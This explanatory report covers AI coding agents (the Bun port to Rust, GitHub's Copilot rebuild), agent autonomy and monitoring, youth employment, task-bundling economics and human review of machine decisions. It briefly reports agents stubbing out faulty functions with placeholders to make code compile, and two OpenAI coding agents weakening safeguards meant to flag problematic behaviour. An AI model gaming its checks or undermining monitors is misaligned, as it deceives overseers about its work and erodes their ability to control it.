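OpenAI found that high-level planning is a very small share of the text its agents produce. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, because a decision about what to build may take one sentence while the code takes thousands of lines. Interviews reported by The Rundown AI are more informative. OpenAI's researchers credited people with a sample of the ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

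### Porting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves. When they forgot, or released the same memory twice, Bun leaked memory or crashed. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these mistakes before a program runs. But Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate them by hand. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once.

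Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and every failure in Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks. The tests are written in a third language, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions.

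Sumner kept the decisions that shaped the whole project. He chose to port Bun, picked Rust over C++, and had everything translated at once. He wanted a faithful copy instead of a redesign so that his team could still maintain it. He decided when to merge the new code into the main version, after confirming that the tests had actually run, and he delayed the official release.

When agents went wrong, Sumner also changed their instructions. Some agents that were told to make the code compile replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. He controlled many individual decisions through a rule, just as the staff who set Freddie Mac's lending formula did.

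People made very few of the line-by-line decisions. The port added just over a million lines, and reading them all in 11 days would have required Sumner to read about one line a second without sleeping. Instead, he compared parts of the code with the original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real mistakes.

The tests and reviewers missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust's compiler deletes that line from release builds, including a step the program needed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success, but outside developers can inspect Bun's code.

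Sumner's team would never have had three engineers spend a year on the port, so the agents did not take that work from them. Agents made the project worth doing, just as spreadsheets made small questions worth asking. But Sumner spent only 11 days on the port, while three engineers working for a year would put in roughly 690, over 60 times as many. If all programming needed this much less labour, developers would need more than 60 times as many projects to keep the same total hours. The savings elsewhere are probably smaller, because most programming has no million-check test suite for checking agents' work. The 11-day figure also leaves out later work, including 11 rounds of security review.

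### GitHub's slower rebuild

GitHub, Microsoft's software-hosting company, rebuilt the program that runs its coding agent, Copilot. The same program serves customers in the terminal, in the cloud and in tools they build themselves (GitHub, 2026), so a mistake in it could affect all of them. The GitHub figures below come from *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot agent |
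|---|---|---|
| Size in Rust | about 780,000 lines | more than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | about three and a half months |
| People | one engineer | one engineer for most of the work, with a team behind |
| Cost of AI | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Estimate without AI | three engineers for a year | a whole team for one or two years |

At GitHub, too, people chose the project and one engineer directed most of it. The project took almost ten times as long as Bun's port but spent less on AI, so the agents' speed probably did not determine how long it took. The time people needed to direct and check the work may have mattered more, though the two projects also differed in what the new program had to do. In both cases, the engineer who led the work estimated the time saved.

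### How much agents finish alone

OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish a task without help. In its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it grouped the tasks researchers gave to agents by how long each would take a person.

| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
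| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates also varied by kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Some kinds of watching are among the tasks agents do best, so people cannot assume they will keep the job of watching while machines do the work.

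OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned to stop delegating tasks that agents fail at, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. The estimates also cover only delegated tasks, so 46 per cent is not the share of all research that agents can do.

Agents that finish more tasks do not speed up research by the same amount, because other steps can still delay it. The evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the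 reasoning.

### Testing judgement separately from coding

If agents only carried out instructions, engineers could leave the coding to them and keep using their own judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of such judgement, the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

Jaffe and Sherburn set eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. The model under test designed an experiment, a separate coding agent carried it out and reported the result, and the model decided what to try next. It could continue until it had used 40 hours on an H100, an advanced AI chip, or until 120 hours had passed. Every model used the same coding agent, so none could score higher by writing better code. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

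They measured judgement by the computing time needed to reach a given score. The best experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's lead is therefore fairly clear, though its size is uncertain. A run by the model also cost about a thirtieth as much as a run by an expert.

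The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, while their final scores still double about every 14.6 months. This can happen if scores rise quickly at the start of a run and then level off, because a slightly better model may then reach an expert's final score much sooner. The three-month figure therefore probably exaggerates how fast the models' judgement is improving in general.

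TasteVal gave every participant the problem to solve, so it did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. *TastyBench* calls choosing a problem "strategic" taste and designing experiments "tactical" taste. Models still trail people on a task closer to strategic taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers agreed with each other about 77 per cent of the time.

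TasteVal scores a choice by its results, while TASTE scores it by agreement with people, so on TASTE a model would lose marks for correctly favouring a proposal whose value the researchers had not yet recognised. TASTE may therefore understate models' judgement, but nobody can yet score research priorities by results, because those take years to appear. Some scientists already ask AI what to investigate. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, found that they often do this when exploring new directions. Once they are developing a specific question, they typically supply the idea themselves and ask ChatGPT to criticise it.

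### How often people step in

Anthropic's earlier study of Claude Code found that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more often. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the longest stretches in which the agent worked alone nearly doubled in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. Users may have come to trust the agent with longer tasks.

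OpenAI's researchers still intervene often on long tasks. Over six months in 2026, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one intervention. The scientists in Liao and colleagues' study followed up on about a third of their requests, for example by asking ChatGPT to check or revise its answer, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. Like the Claude Code logs, these figures don't count people who check the work and accept it without comment.

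Supervisors also have less time for each hour of an agent's work. By October, OpenAI's agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI, up from 3.1 in mid-August. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only supervising could give each hour of an agent's work about ten and a half minutes, down from about 19.

Companies fill the gap with more software. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked more than 21,000 of them, about one in 47,000, before they took effect. Other monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, went to a person, according to IT之家. Engineers also see some of their own agents' work, but no published figure shows how much of it they could realistically change. The monitoring software can fail too. OpenAI reported in October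 that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known employment evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. After accounting for events that affected whole firms, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the less exposed ones. Employment of software developers of that age was nearly 20 per cent below its late 2022 peak. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such fall. *No Widespread Displacement*, a follow-up by the same economists from August 2026, put the gap for young workers in the most exposed jobs at 19 per cent.

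*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) reports that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total headcount shows no discernible fall. This is compatible with the American result. If 80 of the 1,000 people in an occupation are aged 22 to 25, a 19 per cent shortfall in that group amounts to about 15 people, or 1.5 per cent of the total, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

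Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a shared cause such as a weak economy. The Stanford study compares exposed jobs with unexposed ones, which excludes any decline common to both, so the two studies measure different things. They would contradict each other only if young Canadians in exposed jobs had fared no worse than those in other jobs.

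The timing suggests that AI did not cause the whole gap. Young developers' employment began to fall in late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared and no agent could do a junior programmer's work unaided. Interest rates were rising then, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Those causes explain less of the gap that remained in 2026. By then, agents could finish many of the well-defined, hours-long tasks that employers often give beginners. AI therefore probably accounts for part of the current gap, but these studies don't settle how much.

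So far, this resembles the early stages of automation at the telephone exchanges and banks, where employers hired fewer newcomers before total employment fell much. Managers may also come to value agents more than additional colleagues. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents.

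### Where future supervisors would come from

Sumner could direct 64 agents because he had written the first version of Bun and could recognise a bad workaround. Developers usually learn to do this by writing code, making mistakes and having a more experienced colleague correct them. If agents do the beginners' tasks, fewer people get that practice.

A shortage of supervisors would appear slowly. Suppose a developer needs ten years to become a capable supervisor and then works for another 30. An industry that hires 100 beginners a year would have 3,000 supervisors. If it cuts hiring by 19 per cent, to 81 a year, the number of supervisors stays the same for ten years. It then falls by 19 a year, to about 2,810 after 20 years and 2,430 after 40. If hiring recovers after five years, the industry loses only about 95 supervisors, or 3 per cent. A short slump in hiring would therefore do little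 harm, but companies could hire too few beginners for a decade before they noticed a shortage.

The calculation assumes that nobody leaves the industry early and that training takes as long as before. Agents might shorten training by explaining code and answering a beginner's questions at any hour, but they may also remove some chances to learn from people. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, much as visits to bank branches did, and one team ended its office hours. This saves experts time, but their colleagues get fewer chances to watch them work through a difficult fault.

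Companies have little reason to solve this problem alone. A firm that trains a beginner pays for the beginner's mistakes and the senior staff's time, but a competitor can hire that person once they are useful. Each firm may therefore prefer to hire experienced developers, even if training more beginners would leave all of them better off.

The industry may also need fewer supervisors in the 2030s, especially if agents' judgement keeps improving as TasteVal suggests. In that case, training as many developers as before would leave some without work. Companies that cut junior hiring now are in effect relying on this outcome. If they are wrong, they will not be able to fix the shortage quickly by hiring again, because on the assumption above a beginner who starts in 2030 would not be ready to supervise until 2040.

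## What separated the jobs that grew from those that shrank

It is too early to tell whether AI agents will increase or reduce the number of working software developers. In most of the other cases, the effects have had decades to appear. The table below compares all eight cases, with accounting clerks and inventory clerks in separate rows because similar software had opposite effects on them.

| Occupation | What machines took over | Headcount | Human share of decisions | Main cause |
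|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | Routing local calls | Grew nationally for decades, but fell sharply in each converted city | Fell to zero for ordinary local calls | The machine handled the whole call |
| Airline crews | Radio, navigation and engine monitoring | Fewer per flight, very probably more pilots overall | Lower for routine control, still high for choices such as diversions | Growth in flying |
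| Bank tellers | Cash withdrawals, then most branch visits | Grew until about 2010, then fell by about two-fifths | Fell | New branches, then customers who stopped coming |
| Accounting clerks | Filing, arithmetic and routine entries | Fell by about a third | Probably fell | Little extra demand, and harder remaining work |
| Inventory clerks | Tracking and pricing | Nearly tripled | Probably fell | Growth in warehousing, and easier entry |
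| Mortgage underwriters | Judging risk in ordinary applications | Unknown | Fell to under half by 2002 | Software predicted default better |
| Floor traders | Quoting, matching and splitting orders | Fell by about five-sixths | Fell to a small minority | People were too slow |
| Radiologists | Detecting some abnormalities | Up about 10% since 2016 | Almost unchanged | Demand for scans, and rules requiring a physician |
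| Software developers | Most coding and much review | Fewer young developers, total unclear | Fell for line-by-line choices, but people still set goals and approve releases | Agents can finish tasks that take a person hours |

### Six possible causes

The next table checks six possible causes against each case. Some of the entries are judgements on which reasonable people could differ.

| Occupation | Machine handled ordinary cases alone | Demand grew | Customers could bypass the worker | People were too slow | Rule required a person | Automated work was easy to split off |
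|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Airline crews | No | Yes | No | In some emergencies | Yes, two per flight | Yes for the engineer, no for the second pilot |
| Bank tellers | For withdrawals | Yes | Yes, later | No | No | Yes |
| Accounting clerks | For routine entries | Unclear | No | No | No | Yes |
| Inventory clerks | For tracking and pricing | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
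| Mortgage underwriters | Yes | Until the mid-2000s | No | No | No | Yes |
| Floor traders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Radiologists | Rarely | Yes | No | No | Yes, for the final reading | Seldom |
| Software developers | Sometimes | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Partly |

Demand grew in nearly every case, including those in which jobs disappeared. The jobs that grew were those in which an extra sale still needed human time. Another flight needs pilots and another scan needs a radiologist, but another local call on a dial exchange needed no operator. In several cases demand grew mainly for reasons other than automation, such as an ageing population or the deregulation of banks. Spreadsheets are a better example of cheaper work attracting new customers. The cases are stronger evidence that growing demand matters than that automation creates it.

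The share of a job that a machine takes over predicts little about whether employment will grow or shrink, until that share is close to the whole job. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, reports that nineteenth-century machines removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose. Weavers still had to do the remaining 2 per cent, so their employment still depended on how much cloth was sold.

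Employment fell heavily once customers could bypass the worker, as bank customers did by using their phones and investors did by trading on other exchanges. The same happened to travel agents, who are not among the eight cases. Their employment in the United States is more than 60 per cent below its peak during the dot-com boom, according to *The task is not the job*, an article by the economist Luis Garicano in the newsletter Silicon Continent. Relative pay improved for the agents who stayed, who sell planning and luxury trips. Average weekly earnings in the business rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025.

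Speed was decisive only in trading. Pilots, lenders and radiologists usually have enough time to decide themselves, though speed is also the reason aircraft may one day avoid collisions automatically.

Rules kept people in the cockpit and in the reading room, but only the two-pilot rule also fixes a minimum number of jobs.

The last column of the table fits the cases less well, because the number of inventory clerks rose sharply even though employers could easily split off their tracking and pricing work.

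### How automating some tasks makes the others more valuable

When a machine takes over half of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time for the other half. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models what happens if workers use that time to do the remaining tasks better. The name comes from the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used the accident to illustrate production in which one badly done step can ruin the whole product. It makes sense to multiply the qualities of the steps in such work, because adding them would let excellent work on one step make up for complete failure on another.

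Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model's form. A worker divides h hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, a. Spreading the time evenly gives

output before automation = (ah/n)^n

The firm can rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality, θ. If machines take over k tasks, the worker divides the same h hours among the other n − k, so

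output after automation = θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a job has four tasks, and the worker has one unit of time and a productivity of 1, so the quality of each task equals the time spent on it. The worker gives each task a quarter of the time, and output, the product of the four qualities, is (1/4)^4, or 1/256. If machines take over two of the tasks and only match the worker's quality of 0.25, output still quadruples to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1/64, because the worker can now spend half the time on each remaining task.

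In this example, automation raises output as long as the machines' quality, θ, is above 0.125, half the quality the worker used to achieve. This threshold, found by setting the two expressions equal, rises with each further task automated.

| Tasks already automated | Human time per remaining task | Output with machines of quality 0.25 | Quality a machine needs on the next task to keep output from falling |
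|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/256 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/108 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/64 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/64 | 1 |
| 4 | – | 1/256 | – |

When only one task is left to a person, they spend all their time on it, so a machine must reach quality 1 to match them. A machine of quality 0.25 would cut output back to where it started. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of exposure to AI, which add up the tasks a machine could do, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way.

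The size of the gain depends on how much better people work when they have more time. A radiologist who looks at a scan for twice as long does not find twice as many tumours. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the same change (two machines as good as the worker used to be) doubles output instead of quadrupling it.

The last row also leaves out the wage. A firm that automates the final task no longer has to pay a worker, so it may accept worse work. Suppose the output of a worker with one task left sells for $100, the wage is $60, and the price falls in proportion to quality. The firm keeps $40 with the worker and $100 × θ with a free machine of quality θ, so it prefers the machine once θ exceeds 0.4, even though the worker's quality is 1. If the worker's success pushed the wage up to $80, any quality above 0.2 would be enough. This doesn't apply where poor quality is dangerous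 or illegal, as in flying a plane, because a lower price can't make up for it.

Imas argues that firms try hardest to automate jobs with few tasks, because spending $10 million to automate one task makes more sense if it is the only one left than if 19 others still require the same employee. A long-haul lorry driver, whose job is mostly driving, may therefore be at more risk than a management consultant, even though AI can already do more of the consultant's tasks. One reader commented on Imas's essay that workers in jobs like the consultant's could become more valuable as machines take over their tasks, then suddenly lose their jobs when only one task is left.

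Whether more output per worker leads to more jobs still depends on demand, so this focus effect explains rising pay better than rising employment.

The eight cases offer only modest support for this explanation. Imas gives radiologists as an example, but AI has often saved them little time, so they have had little to redirect. Accounting clerks fit better, since their pay rose after software took over their simple work. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) cites some broader evidence from firm-level research by Hampole and colleagues (2025). Higher average exposure to AI reduced firms' demand for labour, but exposure concentrated in a few tasks could increase it, because workers moved to their other tasks.

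People may also keep doing a task that a machine could do because it makes them better at another. *Workflows and Automation* models jobs with this kind of learning. Automating the first few related tasks adds little to output, because workers still do some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because the firm can then use the machines fully. A slow start would therefore be weak evidence that later effects will be small.

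### Whether a task can leave the job

Gans and Goldfarb assume that a worker can hand a task to a machine and concentrate on the rest. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, ask how much that separation costs. In their model of a job with two tasks, AI can either help a person with one task or do it alone while the person does the other. If separating the tasks costs little (a "weak bundle"), AI takes over one and the job narrows. Employment then falls unless a lower price raises demand for the product enough. If separating them costs a lot, the person keeps the whole job and AI makes them better at it.

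Garicano names three things that make tasks hard to separate. The clearest is unpredictable demand. A routine customer service call may turn out to involve a much harder problem, and passing the customer back and forth takes time and loses goodwill. A manager at a Chinese customer service firm that had used AI for two years told Wu that the cost of switching between AI and people would be too high. Doing one task can also improve another. For example, a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better. And if AI drafts a document that a person signs, it may be hard to tell whose mistake caused a failure, so banks, regulators and clients want one person to answer for all of it.

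These conditions fit several of the cases well. A machine could take over cash withdrawals completely because they don't depend on the teller's other work. An accountant who interprets tax law for a client and signs the accounts is harder to replace than a clerk who records transactions. In 2013 Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94 per cent chance of automation, according to Silicon Continent, but the number of people in these jobs has kept growing.

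The reasoning risks being circular if we call a bundle of tasks strong just because the job survived. Garicano admitted in a July 2026 talk that good research on which bundles will survive is lacking (Markus' Academy, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs*, 2026). Bundles can also split, as tellers' sales work and routine transactions did once customers no longer had to visit a branch.

Even a strong bundle of tasks gives a job little protection if software can identify which cases it can handle from start to finish. Freddie Mac's software took over the easy mortgage applications entirely, rather than removing one task from the underwriter's job. Software that clears normal mammograms works the same way. Unpredictable demand protects a job only while nobody can tell the easy cases from the hard ones in advance.

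Protecting one job may also mean losing another. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that a job at the top can survive intact while automation eliminates the less expert job that supported it. Flight engineers lost their role in a similar way, although they were specialists themselves.

### When partial automation is cheaper

Firms may leave work to people because a better machine costs too much. Li and colleagues start from the fact that AI becomes more accurate with more data, more computing power and larger models, but each improvement costs more than the last. Getting from good to nearly perfect can cost many times as much as getting to good. A firm therefore improves its system until the next gain in accuracy would cost more than the labour it saves. It may end up automating all, part or none of the task.

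They applied this to computer vision, software that interprets images, because researchers have measured its costs in detail. They identified 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and used a survey of 3,778 experts to find out how accurately each task had to be done. They estimated the labour saved at each level of accuracy by calculating how much uncertainty the software would leave for a person to resolve. For a firm building its own system, automation was worthwhile for about 11 per cent of the pay attached to these tasks, and most of the saving came from partly automating them.

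That result changes when firms share a system. Suppose a nearly perfect version costs $1 million more than a good one and would save each firm another $20,000 of labour. No single firm would buy it, but 100 firms sharing the cost would each pay $10,000 to save $20,000. Li and colleagues find that sharing makes many more tasks worth automating. Firms that adopt a system typically leave people only a small part of the task.

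Freddie Mac's software fits this pattern because lenders across the country used the same formula, and Freddie Mac kept widening the range of applications it could approve. Radiology software has had less of this advantage because its accuracy often falls when a hospital with different equipment adopts it.

Li and colleagues describe partial automation as a lasting outcome in many tasks, which is plausible where near-perfect accuracy remains expensive. But their estimates depend on the cost of adapting a model to a particular task, and a firm avoids much of that cost if it buys a general-purpose model that is already accurate enough. They also acknowledge that cheaper AI will make more automation worthwhile. Their 11 per cent is better read as a measure of how much the cost of accuracy can limit automation than as a forecast for AI in general.

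### Why headcount and decision-making have different causes

Headcount depends on how much human time each extra sale requires, how fast sales are growing, and whether customers still come to the worker. The expertise the job still requires also matters, because it affects who can do the job and what it pays. None of this determines who makes an individual decision. That depends more on whether software can handle an ordinary case well enough alone, whether a person could respond in time, and whether the law allows a decision without human involvement.

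The same change can therefore push the number of jobs and people's role in decisions in opposite directions. Warehouses hired more inventory clerks while software took over the clerks' judgements about stock. In the Swedish mammography trial, on a smaller scale, people did far fewer readings but a radiologist still decided every case. On the trading floor, both jobs and human decisions declined because software was faster than people and could handle extra orders without them.

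People can also lose decisions without losing their jobs because checking a machine's work takes effort. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. A data scientist, for example, defines a business question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps in a row, the person checks only the draft report, without separately checking the choice of data or the analysis.

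A simplified version of the model shows why a firm might want this even when a person is better at one of the steps. Suppose AI gets each step right nine times in ten and costs nothing to run. A person takes ten minutes to check the final result and has the AI start again if it is wrong. Having AI draft the report takes 11.1 minutes of checking on average. The person could do the analysis by hand in five minutes, which is quicker than having AI do it and checking it separately. But the firm saves time by giving AI the analysis as well, because one check can then cover both steps. That takes 12.3 minutes on average, compared with 16.1 if the person does the analysis and then checks the AI's report.

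Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in records of how people use Anthropic's models. AI did steps in unbroken runs more often than expected by chance. Among similar steps in different workflows, AI was also more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it did. For most occupations, they had to use a language model to estimate the order of tasks, but they found the same pattern in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. These findings support the model but don't prove it, because neighbouring steps may share other features that suit AI.

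The example also shows how an employee can keep the job and lose most of its choices. The data scientist still approves each report, but a well-written draft may hide an error in the data. The human share of the work would be 100 per cent if measured by approved reports, but much lower if measured by the choices made within them.

### A check across all occupations

These eight well-known cases are not a representative sample. People remember bank tellers and radiologists because the results surprised them, and telephone operators because the job almost vanished. Eight cases are also too few to show which of six causes mattered most. Each cause can be present or absent, which allows 64 combinations, so several explanations would fit the cases about equally well.

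Bessen's 2016 study covers American employment by detailed occupation from 1980 to 2013. It measures automation roughly, by the share of workers in each occupation who use computers. Employment grew faster in occupations where more people used computers, by about 1.7 per cent a year at the average level of use. This also held for occupations with more routine tasks and for those with mid-level pay.

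Some of that growth came at the expense of other jobs. An occupation grew more slowly when more of the other workers in its industry used computers. Desktop publishing software, for instance, let graphic designers lay out pages themselves, so publishers employed more designers and fewer typesetters. After allowing for such shifts, the gain was only about 0.45 per cent a year. Over 33 years, that would make an occupation about 16 per cent larger, compared with about 74 per cent at 1.7 per cent a year. Well-paid jobs tended to grow and low-paid ones to shrink, so even a small net gain required many people to learn new skills or change occupation.

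These results make it unlikely that the growing occupations among the eight cases were rare exceptions. They don't prove that computers caused the growth, since employers may have bought more computers for expanding and well-paid occupations. Bessen suggested that the cash machine might be more typical than exceptional, citing the rise in teller employment at the time, but teller employment has since fallen heavily.

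The study is least informative about the changes that did the most damage in the eight cases. Bessen left out work that customers take over themselves, such as checking in for a flight at a kiosk, because it shifts labour without necessarily reducing it. That is reasonable when measuring total employment, but it hides losses in the occupation that used to do the work. Bessen also concentrated on partial automation because complete automation had been rare. In 2013 Frey and Osborne classed 37 occupations, including accountants and bank loan officers, as fully automatable with the technology of the time, but none had been completely automated by 2016. The historical averages therefore describe the effects of machines that still needed somebody in the occupation to operate them.

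## When a human reviewer improves a machine's decision

In the eight cases, many of the people who kept a role now review a machine's output. Underwriters review applications the software did not accept, radiologists check the areas it marks, and engineers check samples of an agent's code. Review improves decisions only if reviewers correct enough of the machine's errors to make up for the correct outputs they overturn and the time they spend.

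### When overriding pays

Let e be the fraction of outputs that the machine gets wrong, c the fraction of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the fraction of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. The review changes the fraction of correct decisions by

ec − (1 − e)f

If some mistakes do more harm than others, each term needs a weight for the harm it avoids or causes. Subtracting the cost of the reviewer's time gives the net benefit.

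Suppose a machine approves or refuses 1,000 loan applications and gets 900 right. A loan officer working alone would get 800 right, avoiding 50 of the machine's 100 errors but making 150 mistakes where the machine was correct. If the officer overrides the machine whenever they disagree, accuracy drops to the officer's own 80%.

The same officer can still help by knowing which disagreements with the machine to act on. The officer may have noticed a forged payslip, or heard that a local employer is about to close. Suppose the officer overrides only 50 decisions, each because of information like this, and is right about 40 of them. The number of correct decisions then rises to 930.

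| | Right without review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer overrides at every disagreement | 900 | 50 | 150 | 800 |
| Officer overrides selectively | 900 | 40 | 10 | 930 |
| Same selective officer, better machine | 990 | 4 | 11 | 983 |

Review helps if the officer is right in more than half of the overrides, even if the officer is less accurate than the machine overall. That gets harder as the machine improves. In the last row, the officer still catches 40 per cent of errors and overturns about 1 per cent of correct decisions, but the machine makes so few errors that the review does harm.

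At five minutes a file, the selective officer spends 83 hours to gain 30 correct decisions, or nearly three hours for each. That may be worthwhile for a mortgage but not for a $20 card payment.

In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) argues that anyone claiming to have saved labour must count this checking, along with handling exceptions, correcting mistakes and maintaining the software. Automating most cases can still increase the total work. Suppose 100 files take 100 hours, of which 20 difficult ones take 60. Software then handles the other 80, but staff spend 20 hours checking them, at 15 minutes each, and 25 hours on corrections and maintenance. With the 60 hours for the difficult files, the total is now 105 hours.

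### From chess teams to the 2024 meta-analysis

For some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person with a computer could beat a computer alone. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They ran several chess programs, and their advantage was knowing which one to trust in which kind of position and when to override it. Chess programs then lost most of the weaknesses that such players knew how to exploit. By the late 2010s a human partner rarely improved on the best programs and could easily make their moves worse.

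In an experiment that Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz published in 2023, professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Seeing the clinical history improved their accuracy on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. The predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

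Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image, so a misleading shadow could count twice. The researchers concluded that unless training or better software can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

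In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations generally did better than people alone but, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly from decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed gains. Combinations also tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better.

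The last result suggests that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when the machine has made a mistake. This is an average, so a reviewer with private information, like the loan officer above, could still improve the machine's decision. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the same pattern holds, human review is now less likely to improve decisions on those tasks.

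### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the clearest recent test of doctors working with AI, doctors again did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language model* (2025) evaluated AMIE, a Google language model tuned for diagnosis, on 302 difficult published cases. Two clinicians read each case, and the researchers chose at random which one could consult AMIE and which had only search engines and standard references. Clinicians with AMIE included the correct diagnosis in their ten leading possibilities 52 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for those without it and 59 per cent for AMIE alone.

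The Swedish mammography trial is more encouraging. Radiologists with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms, but the trial had no group in which AI worked alone.

Other medical studies from 2026 compared doctors with AI instead of combining them. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes one where an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of emergency-room cases, against 55 per cent for physicians. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the machine-learning professor Gustavo Carneiro objected that the task was to give a second opinion from records, not to make decisions or manage a patient in real time.

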